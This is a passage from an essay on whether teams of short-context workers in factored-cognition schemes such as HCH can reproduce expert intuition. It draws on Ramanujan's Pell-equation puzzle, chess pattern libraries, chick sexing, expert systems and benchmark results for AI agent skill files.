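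They add that valid cues must be specifiable in principle, even if the expert doesn't know what they are. Sometimes specifying them is easy. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that predicted that person's judgements from the eleven test scores,

judgement = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁ + constant,

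where each x is a score and each w is the weight the clinician seemed to give it. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because people are inconsistent and formulas aren't.

Eleven workers could each multiply one score by its weight, and a twelfth could add up the results. None of them would need to know any psychology. But the clinicians were working from eleven numbers that were weak cues, and they hadn't learned a large number of patterns. Goldberg's result is therefore encouraging for fields where intuition isn't very good, but it gives little reason to expect that a short formula could replace a chess master or a fire commander.

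In fields where intuition is reliable, short-context workers struggle to meet the condition about practice. Someone who keeps no memory between tasks never learns whether the building collapsed or the infant fell ill, so he can't develop skilled intuition on the job, however regular the environment. He must already have it from earlier training, or someone else must collect the outcomes and turn them into instructions he can follow in fifteen minutes.

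## The argument that short-context workers cannot supply a pattern library

Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 mathematical results in his short life, and later mathematicians have proved almost all of them. He credited his insights to his family goddess. Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) uses him as a hard case for HCH, an imagined tree of people who answer questions by consulting copies of themselves.

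Christiano had hoped that HCH could "epistemically dominate" other computations, which roughly means knowing everything they know. Zhu imagined an AI system that proves theorems the way Ramanujan did. To dominate it, HCH would apparently have to reach the same insights by breaking the reasoning into explicit verbal steps, and Zhu saw no reason to expect that it could. He accepted that explicit steps are enough to check Ramanujan's results, since mathematicians have checked most of them, but he doubted that such steps could produce the intuitions behind the results. He added that nobody since Ramanujan had reasoned in his style.

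The last point is weak evidence, because an ability can be very rare and still be divisible into parts. The difference between checking and producing matters more, and it makes Ramanujan a bigger problem for HCH than for debate.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar objection in a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*. He said that geniuses like Ramanujan seem to need "magic flashes of intuition", and that these don't sound decomposable. Shah did not think the objection was decisive, and said that after a day's thought he might put the chance that factored cognition basically works anywhere between 20 and 80 per cent. Buck Shlegeris, the other guest, put it at 30 to 50 per cent.

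Zhu and Shah had the same story about Ramanujan in mind. It concerns a magazine puzzle simple enough to work through in full.

### The house-number puzzle

The *Strand Magazine* published the puzzle in December 1914, and Bhavana's *Timeless Geniuses, Celestial Clocks and Continued Fractions* reprints it. A man's friend lives on a street in the Belgian town of Louvain, where the houses on his side are numbered one, two, three and so on. The house numbers below his add up to the same total as those above it. There are more than fifty houses but fewer than five hundred. What is the friend's house number?

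Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis, an Indian student at Cambridge, found the answer by trial and error in a few minutes. He then read the puzzle to Ramanujan, who was cooking their lunch. According to Mahalanobis's account, which the Chennai mathematics institute IMSc has put online, Ramanujan immediately dictated a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for this street and for longer and longer ones. Ramanujan explained that he saw at once what form the solution would take. He only had to ask himself which continued fraction it was, and "the answer came to my mind".

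Let n be the number of houses and x the number of the friend's house. The house numbers below x add up to x(x − 1)/2, and those above it add up to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. Setting the two equal gives

x² = n(n + 1)/2.

Multiplying both sides by 8 and rearranging gives

(2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1.

A team of workers needs only the first equation. For each of the 451 values of n from 50 to 500, a worker calculates n(n + 1)/2 and checks whether it is a perfect square, without having to know that the question is about houses. The worker who gets n = 50 finds 1,275, which falls between 35² = 1,225 and 36² = 1,296. The worker who gets n = 288 finds 41,616, which is 204², so the friend lives at number 204 in a street of 288 houses.

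A little insight makes the search much shorter. Because n and n + 1 have no common factor, their product can be twice a square only if the odd one is a square and the even one is twice a square. The range contains seven odd squares, from 81 to 441, and only 289 is next to a number that is twice a square (288 = 2 × 144). Mahalanobis didn't record his method, but a shortcut like this would explain how one person could finish in a few minutes.

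Ramanujan's solution is more general. The second equation means that (2n + 1)/x is very slightly more than √8, so solving the puzzle amounts to finding fractions that are extremely close to √8. A continued fraction is a standard tool for this:

√8 = 2 + 1/(1 + 1/(4 + 1/(1 + 1/(4 + …)))),

where 1 and 4 alternate for ever. Cutting it off at successive points gives a series of unusually accurate fractions, called convergents. Flying Colours Maths' *strand puzzle* lists the first eight:

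2/1, 3/1, 14/5, 17/6, 82/29, 99/35, 478/169, 577/204.

Every second convergent solves the equation. 17/6 gives house 6 in a street of 8, and 99/35 gives house 35 in a street of 49. 577/204 gives the *Strand*'s street, and the next solution is house 1,189 in a street of 1,681. Bhavana explains, using the equivalent fraction for √2, that every solution in positive whole numbers must appear among the convergents, so no other street in the range fits.

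Mathematicians call an equation of this form Pell's equation, and solving it with continued fractions is textbook number theory. Ramanujan worked extensively on continued fractions. His flash of insight was therefore much like that of the student who heard "A river steamer" and knew what sort of problem was coming, though Ramanujan had a far richer library of patterns.

The story is not very reliable. Mahalanobis had forgotten the details and remembered a puzzle about two British officers billeted in Paris. He also recalled that the first term of the continued fraction gave his own answer, but the fraction for √8 gives streets of one, eight and 49 houses before 288. Nobody can be sure how quickly the idea came or exactly what Ramanujan dictated.

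#### Finding the general answer by trial

Shah suggested that a tree of workers could replace a flash of insight either by trying a vast number of possibilities or by discovering intuitions that work in practice and then relying on them.

Both ideas get surprisingly far here. Workers who check every street up to 500 houses find that x can be 1, 6, 35 or 204. Suppose someone now asks whether each of these numbers is a fixed combination of the two before it:

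next x = a × (current x) + b × (previous x).

If a and b are whole numbers from −10 to 10, there are 441 pairs to try. Only a = 6 and b = −1 fit, since 6 × 6 − 1 = 35 and 6 × 35 − 6 = 204. The rule gives 6 × 204 − 35 = 1,189 as the next x, which is correct. Two small searches have produced a rule for the whole class of streets, but they don't prove that it always works.

But someone had to think to look for this kind of rule. A mathematician would try it early because many other sequences follow such rules, and would think of continued fractions because they solve Pell's equation. Search now does part of the work, but deciding what to search through still requires recognition.

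Shlegeris objected on the Future of Life Institute podcast that a trained model can't imitate a huge search unless some way to the same answer takes less computation. Shah replied that a flash of insight proves there is an efficient way, because a human brain has just used it. He said it is an open question whether training would find it. His reply is sound, but that brain had learned mathematics for years, so it doesn't follow that there is an efficient way for workers who know none of that mathematics.

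Mathematicians have turned a small part of this kind of insight into a procedure. *Telescoping continued fractions for the error term in Stirling's formula* (2022) retells Mahalanobis's story and gives a technique for answering "Which continued fraction?" when the fraction has a certain form. A worker could follow the technique, but only after suspecting that the answer was a continued fraction.

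### The argument in five premises

Neither Zhu nor Shah sets out the objection step by step. A version that also draws on the psychology of expertise might run as follows:

1. Making discoveries in a hard field requires recognising promising ideas, which takes a pattern library.
2. The library is large and slow to learn.
3. A short-context worker starts without the library and can't learn it in the time available.
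4. A team can't make up for this by splitting the library among its members, or by emulating it cheaply through explicit steps.
5. Nobody can write the library down in a form that the workers could use.

If all of this is true, a team of short-context workers can't make the discoveries that experts make, unless it can consult someone or something that already has the library.

The first premise has good evidence in chess but less in mathematical discovery, and the house-number puzzle shows that it fails for problems small enough to search exhaustively. The second premise is fairly secure, although the figure of 50,000 chunks is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Whether a written text could replace the library is a large, separate question. The remaining claims are that workers can't learn the library in time and that a team can't split or emulate it.

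### What a worker can learn in fifteen minutes

At eight seconds a chunk, a worker with fifteen minutes could store about 112 chunks, or roughly 0.2 per cent of a library of 50,000. At that rate, 447 workers would have enough total time to store the whole library, and a thousand beginners could store it twice over. But the patterns would be scattered among hundreds of people, who would have no time left to use them and would forget them when the task ended. The calculation also assumes that someone has already picked out the patterns worth learning.

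Shah makes a similar point about mathematics in an earlier podcast, the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, using a version of Ought's textbook problem. If people who know no differential geometry and have ten minutes each can't solve the last problem in a textbook on the subject, iterated amplification that starts from them will have the same weakness.

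Rafael Harth explains in *Intuition* why more workers may not help. He describes a person's abilities as a set of primitives, which are mental steps where the person is aware of the result but not of how it was produced. Most people have a primitive for catching a ball and another for knowing that 8 × 5 is 40. A computer scientist may know 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in one step, while someone else has to keep doubling. A chess master has primitives for sensing how promising certain arrangements of pieces are. On this view, all thinking consists of such steps, and people call a result intuitive when they can't explain it afterwards.

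Factored cognition must therefore either help workers acquire new primitives or rely on the ones they already have. Harth thinks that new primitives usually come from experience and talent. He suspects that the popular claim that mastery takes 10,000 hours is not literally true, but he considers anything in that range out of reach for HCH. Ten thousand hours would be 40,000 tasks of fifteen minutes each. Ought's three-layer tree contains about 25 times as many hours, but they are divided among a million people. Harth concludes that a tree can start with an expert's primitives but can't add much to them.

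He seems right about what the workers can learn. But he calls a primitive indivisible only from the perspective of awareness, and people who reach 1,024 by repeated doubling take several small steps to an answer that others reach in one. A team might likewise be able to use small steps to reach the answers an expert gets from primitives, even if no member ever acquires those primitives.

### Copying the whole library

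The simplest reply is that every worker could have a complete pattern library if the workers were copies of a grandmaster or calls to a trained model. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Shlegeris emphasises that the builders of such a system can select and train people, for example by giving them a month-long course and keeping the best half.

This refutes the claim that the workers start without a pattern library. The short time limit also matters much less once they have one, because a master can play very well with a few seconds per move.

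However, copies of a library all have the same gaps. In de Groot's position A, all five experts missed the winning bishop capture. A tree of copies of one expert could still do better than the original by giving each of White's 56 legal moves to a different copy, so that one of them would have to consider the capture. That copy would then have to see that giving up a strong attacking bishop for a knight was worthwhile. A few short lines of analysis might convince him, but if he undervalues what White gets in return, so will every other copy he consults.

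Copying the full library into each workspace also defeats part of the purpose of factored cognition. Ought wanted people to be able to inspect the steps of the reasoning, but the hardest step may take place inside a single worker who can't explain it. And dividing the labour doesn't create the library, which the grandmaster built up over years of play or the model acquired in training. Copying therefore can't help in a field where nobody has learned the patterns yet.

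### Splitting it into a hundred parts

Suppose that each of 100 workers learns a different 500 patterns and the moves they suggest. At eight seconds a pattern, this takes each worker about 67 minutes, compared with 111 hours for one person to learn all 50,000. This example relaxes the rules, since the learning takes longer than fifteen minutes and the workers must remember the patterns from one task to the next. Everyone then sees the whole board and reports any familiar patterns.

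Workers who each report the patterns they see could describe the position fairly well, because many chess patterns are local. Two workers may both report the pawn on g2, one as part of a pawn chain and the other as part of a castled king's position, but the overlap does no harm because they agree on where the pawn stands.

Overlap matters more when the patterns suggest moves. Suppose White has castled and has a knight on f3. One worker knows a pattern in which this knight moves to g5 to attack Black's king. Another knows that a knight on f3 helps guard the pawn on h2, which Black's queen and bishop are attacking along a diagonal. If the knight leaves, Black's bishop can take the pawn with check, and White's king can't recapture because the queen protects the bishop. Both workers have recognised a real pattern, but neither knows that the other's pattern depends on the same knight.

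The team could add workers to look for such conflicts. Ten patterns on the board form 45 pairs, which are easy to compare. But a conflict may involve three or four patterns, and someone has to know how to resolve it. No one could learn a separate answer for each pair in the library, since 50,000 patterns form about 1.25 billion pairs. A master avoids much of this work because his templates store many pieces together, with plans for the whole arrangement. The team could give each template to one worker, but other workers would hold the patterns that fill its slots.

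#### Who ranks the proposals?

Even without conflicts, the workers may suggest eight different moves. A vote favours whichever move goes with the most patterns. In position A, one worker might know the pattern behind the bishop capture while a dozen others favour routine attacking moves. That worker can't tell the team how much better the capture is, because he doesn't know the others' patterns.

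A natural improvement is to give each pattern a weight and add up the weights for each move:

score of a move = w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …,

with one w for every recognised pattern that supports it. The program CHUMP chose moves by a vote somewhat like this, and played badly.

Dividing a pattern library among workers is difficult partly because each pattern's correct weight depends on the others. Suppose players win 60 per cent of their games after making a certain move when pattern A is present, which is ten points better than even. Pattern B nearly always appears alongside A, so the record for B is also 60 per cent. If one worker knows only A and another knows only B, each gives the move ten points. The total is 20, though the two patterns together are worth only about ten. To correct this, someone has to compare positions where both patterns appear with positions where only one does. A single learner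 who keeps track of all the patterns can adjust the weights together, but workers who each study their own 500 patterns cannot do so unless they pool their results.

The team could also rank the moves by looking ahead. It would have to show every new position to all 100 workers, because any of them might recognise something. Following the 35 moves that a grandmaster typically mentioned in position A would take 3,500 looks. That is manageable, and looking ahead would catch simple mistakes such as leaving h2 unguarded. But someone would still have to judge the position at the end of each line, which raises the same problem of combining the workers' reports.

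The claim that a pattern library can't be split is too strong. A team can divide the work of recognising separate patterns, though this takes perhaps 100 times as many looks. It is difficult to divide the knowledge of how the patterns relate to one another, and much of a master's advantage may come from that knowledge.

### Emulating the library step by step

A team could also try to get the answer without any worker learning a chess pattern. A balanced discrimination net would need only about 16 yes-or-no tests to find one chunk among 50,000.

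Workers could carry out these tests one at a time. A worker reads a card, checks whether there is a white pawn on f2, answers yes, and passes the position to whoever holds the card for that branch. The next test might be for g2. After 16 answers, the last worker reads out the name of a chunk and perhaps a move to consider. If each answer takes ten seconds, the team needs 160 seconds for one part of the board. A master covers the board in five seconds with about 20 fixations, which would take the team 320 tests. With enough workers, the team could examine all 20 areas at once and finish in the same 160 seconds.

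Short-context workers can emulate a pattern library with little work if it already exists as a small net of tests, contrary to the claim that they can't. Errors would be manageable. If each answer is right 99 per cent of the time, the chance of getting all 16 right is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85 per cent, and the team could improve on this by having several people do each test. The larger uncertainty is whether the net captures enough of a master's skill, because programs of this kind imitate how masters remember positions much better than how they choose moves.

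#### Who builds the net?

The team uses only 16 tests for each chunk, but a balanced net with 65,536 end points contains 65,535 tests, each on its own card. Somebody has to choose the test for every card. The computer models acquire their tests by studying one position after another.

A team can't easily skip this experience by trying patterns at random. There are about 1.9 trillion ways to place five pieces on a chessboard, counting the six kinds of piece in both colours. If 50,000 of these arrangements were useful, that would be about one in 38 million. Most of the rest never occur in a sensible game, so it helps to learn from real games.

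Short-context workers could also carry out the learning procedure by hand. One would sort a position to a chunk, another would compare the two, and a third would add a card to a shared file. Shah's idea of discovering intuitions that work in practice could operate similarly, with workers testing each new rule against the results of past games and keeping the ones that do well. But the file would then hold everything the team had learned, persisting from task to task and growing with every game, while the workers forgot what they had done. The team would have built and be running a single learning system. The experience that makes the library valuable would still have to accumulate in one place, even though the workers divide the labour of running it.

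#### A neural network by hand

The Google DeepMind chess network is a more realistic library than the net because it plays at grandmaster level. Suppose that scoring one move used each of its 270 million learned numbers in only one multiplication, and that a worker with a calculator needed ten seconds for each multiplication. Scoring the move would take one worker 2.7 billion seconds, or about 86 years. A worker could do 90 multiplications in fifteen minutes, so finishing in that time would take three million workers. Scoring all 56 legal moves in position A would take 168 million. These figures are too low, because the network uses most of its numbers more than once.

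In factored cognition, a trained model is supposed to imitate the tree, so nobody has to run one this large. That is little help here, because this tree's only purpose is to reproduce the output of a trained network, and anyone who could write its instructions would already have the network.

Emulation also removes most of the understanding that small steps were meant to provide. The worker who checks for a pawn on g2 knows that the answer is correct but not why the question matters. If a card had the wrong branch on it, every worker could do their job perfectly and the team would still recommend a bad move. Similarly, a person who approves every multiplication in the neural network has learned nothing about whether to trust the move.

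### The cost of understanding what the library does

Workers might instead study a trained system until they understand how and why it succeeds, and then reason the same way themselves. Commenting on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, the researcher Wei Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse engineer the imagined theorem prover in this way. Dai found this plausible but questioned how many resources it would take.

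Christiano had assumed that understanding a computation would take only modestly more steps than simulating it. If HCH could simulate a computation in N steps, then kN steps should be enough for HCH to learn all the knowledge in the computation, where k is a fixed number. Doubling the size of the computation would then only double the number of steps needed to understand it.

Dai argued that the work required could easily grow faster than N, and perhaps faster than any fixed power of N. Workers can simulate a computation by following its instructions, but to understand it they may have to untangle a complicated algorithm and develop new theory to explain why it works. To understand a theorem prover like Ramanujan, Dai suggested, they might need a good theory of logical uncertainty, or how confident to be in mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. They would then have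 to work out how the system uses an approximation to that theory to guide its search for proofs.

A hypothetical example shows how much the rate of growth matters. If a computation has a million steps and k is 10, understanding it takes ten million steps on Christiano's assumption. If the number of steps needed grows with the square of N instead, it takes a trillion. If that number doubles with every added step, no conceivable tree could carry them all out.

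Dai did not prove that understanding takes this much work, and for some systems it clearly doesn't. The formulas that Goldberg fitted to clinicians' judgements have eleven weights and are easy to understand. Researchers have also found signs of look-ahead inside a chess network, but those findings explain only a small part of how it chooses its moves. Dai's doubt seems reasonable for large learned systems, because a person can carry out every step of a calculation without knowing why it works.

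He also described an option that takes less work. HCH could accept only the computations it understood within kN steps and treat the rest as problematic. It would then reject whatever the workers couldn't follow in time, which might include the best ideas of an AI system that reasoned like Ramanujan.

Dai also noticed that if overseers understand everything a model does while they train it by small adjustments, they are in effect programming it by hand, and could probably find a more efficient way to program it. If workers understood every pattern in a chess library and why it was there, they might not need to train a network to hold the patterns, because they could write them down themselves.

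## Whether a pattern library can be written down

Short-context workers wouldn't have to learn an expert's patterns if they could look them up. The argument against teams of such workers therefore assumes that nobody can write down a pattern library in a form the workers could use. People have tried in several fields, for human readers and for machines, and the results varied greatly by field.

### A one-minute lesson in sexing chicks

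Egg producers want to remove male chicks early, because males eat feed and never lay. The visible signs of sex take about a month to appear, so specialists called sexers open the vent of a chick a few hours old and look for the bead, a bump the size of a pinhead. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that experts often claim to have no idea how they decide, and compares them with chess players who just "see" the next move.

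For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed five professional chick sexers, who said they took about 2.4 months on average to reach 95 per cent accuracy. Most of them took several years, at roughly a million birds a year, to reach their best accuracy of about 99.4 per cent.

The psychologist Irving Biederman had looked at pictures of chicks' genitals on and off for almost two decades without working out how the sexes differed. He and Maggie Shiffrar then watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in each of 18 published pictures. Once they knew where to look, the difference was simple. The genital bead bulges outward in males and is flat or hollow in females.

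Biederman and Shiffrar put instructions for sexing chicks on a single page that took about a minute to read. The page explains how to find the bead, which looks round in males, like a ball or a watermelon, and flat or like an upside-down pine tree in females. Sketches show two examples of each. They tested 36 students and faculty members with no experience of chicks on 18 pictures, half of them of males, and then tested them again with the pictures in a different order. Only some of the participants read the page between the two tests.

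| Group | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners who read the page | 60.5% | 84% |
| Beginners who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Five professional sexers | 72% | not retested |

The beginners who read the page also started to make the professionals' mistakes. Across the 18 pictures, the correlation between the two groups' scores rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

A minute's reading did not make anyone better than a professional at the real job. The pictures came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types, and a professional with a live chick can press on the bead to bring out its shape. Biederman and Shiffrar also derived their rule from the same 18 pictures they used in the test, so it may suit those pictures unusually well. Still, Carlson agreed that the sketches showed the right difference, and some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so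 the rule doesn't apply only to those pictures.

The case was easy because one feature reveals the sex of most chicks, and anyone can tell a bulge from a hollow from almost any angle. Beginners only needed to learn where to look, which words and a sketch can teach. Biederman and Shiffrar give a similar example with seven tanks, three of them from the Warsaw Pact. A reader can sort them perfectly after learning that only the Warsaw Pact tanks have turrets with a completely rounded back.

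The rule stops working when a chick's bead has an unusual shape. In a sample of 10,000 chicks, the two most common types made up 64 per cent of males and 57 per cent of females, but one pair of male types accounted for only 0.58 per cent. Sexers spent much of their later training on rare types like these. One said there were 45 types of each sex, and another had heard there were more than a thousand.

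The rare types matter commercially. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a sexer one cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so anyone below about 97.2 per cent accuracy lost money. A professional at 99.4 per cent would earn $7.84 per thousand birds. Reading the page taught the beginners most of what there was to see, but they scored 89.8 per cent when Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the pictures by how common each type is. At that accuracy, they would owe the hatchery $26.72 per thousand birds.

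### Hundreds of rules for a machine

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers building expert systems tried to go much further than a single rule. They interviewed specialists and wrote down what they knew as "if this, then that" rules for a program to apply. These rules resemble the pairs of pattern and response that Chase and Simon proposed for chess masters, except that somebody had to put each rule into words.

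In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a program that used about 500 rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. Under one rule, roughly, if a bacterium is rod-shaped and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it belongs to the group *Bacteroides*. Physicians and programmers built up the rules by working through cases, running the program and correcting its errors.

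When two rules with strengths a and b supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined them as

a + b(1 − a),

so strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.8. This exaggerates the evidence if both rules depend on the same underlying sign, which is also the difficulty that arises when workers each learn separate chess patterns. MYCIN's designers advised putting related signs into a single rule, but whoever wrote the rule had to know that the signs were related.

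Victor Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN, a program built from written rules, on ten cases of meningitis in 1979. Eight specialists judged its recommendations and those of human doctors without knowing which were which. They rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five specialists on Stanford's faculty. On this narrow task, the written rules were about as good as the experts, though doctors never used MYCIN in routine practice.

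The rules were less useful to people. William Clancey tried to teach medical students with them and found that they left out too much. A rule recorded what to conclude from certain signs, but usually not why the conclusion followed or why a doctor would ask about one thing before another. A program could apply such a rule without understanding it, but a student needed the explanation to remember the rule and to know when to make an exception.

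R1, later called XCON, had more commercial success. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote it for the Digital Equipment Corporation, which sold computers in a vast number of combinations. It checked whether each order was complete and worked out how the parts should fit together. McDermott described it as recognising what to do at each step, with little need for search. The company used it on tens of thousands of orders, with a reported accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent.

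R1 had fewer than 800 rules in 1980 and more than 3,000 about four years later, as the company added products and engineers found gaps. McDermott noticed that experts could not readily list the exceptions to their own rules but were good at saying what was wrong with a particular configuration. Engineers therefore learned many rules only after the program made a mistake. Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, called the slow extraction of knowledge from experts the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck."

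Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky showed in 1980 that expertise is hard to write down partly because experts can't fully state what they know. They compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases, one from a plant pathologist and one that a program derived from several hundred diagnosed cases. Both sets used the same kind of written rule, but on new cases the program's rules ranked the correct disease first about 98 per cent of the time and the expert's about 72 per cent. Good written rules were therefore possible, but the expert couldn't produce them by reflecting on what he knew. He was still needed to decide which features of a plant to record.

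Short-context workers could use rules like these. Checking whether a bacterium is rod-shaped, or whether a cabinet has room for another part, is a small task that needs little knowledge of the whole case. So at least some expert patterns can be written down for such workers. But MYCIN and R1 each covered a narrow task in which people had already named the relevant features, whereas chess masters may have no words for many of their chunks.

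### A wiki of proof techniques

Mathematicians have tried to write their patterns down for one another. In 2009, according to Wikipedia's *Timothy Gowers*, the Fields medalist Gowers started the Tricki with Olof Sisask and Alex Frolkin. It was a wiki of problem-solving techniques, and anyone could write or edit its articles. Carr welcomed it on the American Mathematical Society's blog for graduate students as something students could both learn from and contribute to.

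Some of the advice was very specific, such as using a Fourier transform to turn a linear differential equation into a polynomial one. A reader can easily identify a linear differential equation. Other advice was general, such as inventing an easier problem that sheds light on the one you can't solve. This is good advice, but the reader still has to find the right easier problem, which may take the kind of recognition the reader lacks.

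Even a specific technique is useless to a reader who doesn't think to look it up, and the less eminent mathematicians in DeFranco's study often failed to use what they already knew. The Tricki tried to help by letting readers search by the kind of problem they were trying to solve, which works if they can identify the kind. The physics students sorted problems by the objects in them, so a beginner with the block falling onto a spring would probably look under springs instead of conservation of energy.

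According to its front page, the Tricki is now a static copy from August 2020 that nobody actively maintains, though it still has "a number of excellent articles". Nobody seems to have measured whether those articles helped readers solve problems.

The Tricki's decline is weak evidence about intuition, because a volunteer project can fail for many other reasons. Few people know a research field well enough to describe its techniques, and those who do are usually busy with their own research. The front page also recommends MathOverflow, where a mathematician can post a particular research question and another may recognise the problem and reply. The person who replies has to put only one piece of knowledge into words, and doesn't have to guess in advance who will need it.

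### Skill files for AI agents

Developers now write expertise down in skill files for AI agents, which already know a great deal. A skill file contains instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts or reference material. The agent can read it while working, and the underlying model does not change. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million of these packages online, most of them short, and tested whether good ones help.

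Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. They used 87 tasks in areas such as finance, natural science and cybersecurity, each with an automatic check of the result. People had written the skill files from public sources or their own experience, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer to a particular task. On average, the agents passed 33.9 per cent of the tasks without the files and 50.5 per cent with them. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

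One task was to identify stations at risk of flooding from records of river flow. Without the skill file, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9 per cent of the time. The file named the log-Pearson type III distribution, which American hydrologists normally use, and gave the commands for applying it. With the file, the pass rate rose to 68.5 per cent. Like the page about chicks, the file showed readers where to direct an ability they already had, so it would do little for someone who had never studied statistics.

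The average gain probably overstates how much skill files help with ordinary tasks. Reviewers threw out tasks on which the files made no measurable difference, and Li and colleagues chose files from the top quarter by quality. They also didn't compare the files with irrelevant text of the same length, although it's hard to see how irrelevant text would have led an agent to the right distribution.

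Short files helped more than long ones. Li and colleagues grouped the tasks by the length of their instructions, and the two shorter groups gained 19.0 and 21.5 points. The longest gained 0.7, though it contained only five tasks. The difference may be partly because difficult tasks need longer instructions. The files made performance worse on 13 tasks. Li and colleagues examined some of these and found that a recommended procedure had led agents away from a simpler approach that would have worked. They blame files that describe one correct method but give no guidance on when not to use it.

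#### Files that models write for themselves

A model that already has a large pattern library might be able to write its own instructions. Li and colleagues tested this by having one session of an agent write skill files for a task without solving it. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those files.

| Agent | No file | File it wrote | File people wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
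| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did worse with their own files than with none. The average loss was smaller, at 1.3 points, in an earlier version of the benchmark, which the survey *SoK* (2026) summarises.

These results are weaker evidence about a model's ability to write down what it knows than they seem. In 10 of 12 runs that Li and colleagues examined from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the files. In some Claude Code runs, writing the files took effort away from the task. Other failures did come from the contents. In one file, the model confidently wrote that a scanned object's measurements were in millimetres, and the agent that relied on it got the object's mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-written file for the same task included a warning against this assumption.

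*SkillGenBench* (2026) points out another limitation. The agents wrote their files after seeing the task and used them straight away, so they had no chance to work through many similar tasks and record what they had learned.

Revision seems to help a lot. *Skill$^{\infty}$* (2026) describes a system that starts with a generic skill file and improves it automatically. On SkillsBench, an agent with the improved files passed 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 56.4 per cent with files written by people, 45.5 per cent with none and 42.9 per cent with files it had simply written for itself. The lead over human writers is only 4.3 points on one benchmark. But together with the soybean rules, these results suggest that an expert's or a model's first attempt doesn't show how much can be written down.

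### When a short text is enough

In both chick sexing and the flood task, a few features or facts settle most cases, and the reader can check or apply them without further training. When a text fails, it's usually because there are too many exceptions or because the reader can't tell which part applies.

Chess has both problems. A book of 50,000 patterns, each described with a suggested move in 20 words, would contain a million words. In fifteen minutes, a worker who reads 250 words a minute would get through about 187 patterns, which is less than 0.4 per cent of the book.

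A long book could still be usable if the writer organised it like a discrimination net, so that nobody had to read it from cover to cover. But the writer would first have to break down judgements, such as whether the king's side is weakened, into features a beginner can see. The writer would also have to explain what to do when a position matches several patterns with different recommended moves, and those explanations could easily take up more space than the patterns.

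A very short text can always solve a single problem. In de Groot's position A, the advice "consider taking the knight with the bishop" would have pointed all five experts who missed the winning move to it. But the writer would have needed to recognise the move first, and the advice would be useless or harmful in most other positions. Similarly, in SkillsBench, one of the most successful files that an agent wrote for itself listed the exact parts of a web page that needed fixing and the items that the automatic check would look for, so it was no help with any other page.

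The useful texts are more general than an answer key and more specific than a maxim such as "attack a weakened king's side". They apply to many cases, and the reader can tell which ones. A model might be able to write such a guide from a large body of data for people who never see the data, but this is a harder version of the same problem because the readers would also need a way to check the guide.

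### Teaching by example

A teacher can also pass on a pattern by showing examples, without describing it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for concepts that were absent from human games but could be taught to another network with example positions.

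Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on some of these concepts, studied others with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally tried a new set. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total. They received no written rules, so they had to work out what the examples had in common.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

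All four players improved, but the gains look less impressive when the percentages are converted to numbers of puzzles. The percentages are consistent with sets of 12 puzzles for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean they solved five, three, two and one more puzzles, respectively. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with unusual puzzles or from differences in difficulty between the sets. The players also failed to learn one of the concepts.

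Schut and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in 2025, concluding that machine-guided teaching is possible "at the highest human level". The study suggests that people can learn something from a trained network without anyone turning it into rules. But the learners were grandmasters, some of the best prepared in the world. A grandmaster can see what is new in an example because he already recognises nearly everything else in it, whereas a beginner would see only a complicated position.

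Philip Kellman, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, has used examples with much less advanced learners. In his perceptual training in mathematics, students do many exercises that take a few seconds each, and they get feedback after every answer. In one exercise, students see an equation such as 3x + 5 = 20 − 2x and choose which of several other equations is a correct rearrangement of it, such as 3x + 2x = 20 − 5. They don't solve the equation, and nobody explains the rules of algebra to them. The examples keep changing, so students gradually learn to notice the structure that matters and ignore the numbers and letters.

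Kellman, Christine Massey and colleagues tried this with students who had taken algebra and could usually solve simple equations correctly, but took nearly half a minute on each. After short training sessions on two days, the students took about 12 seconds, even though they had not practised solving equations. They already knew the rules from class, so they probably learned from the examples to see quickly which rule applied.

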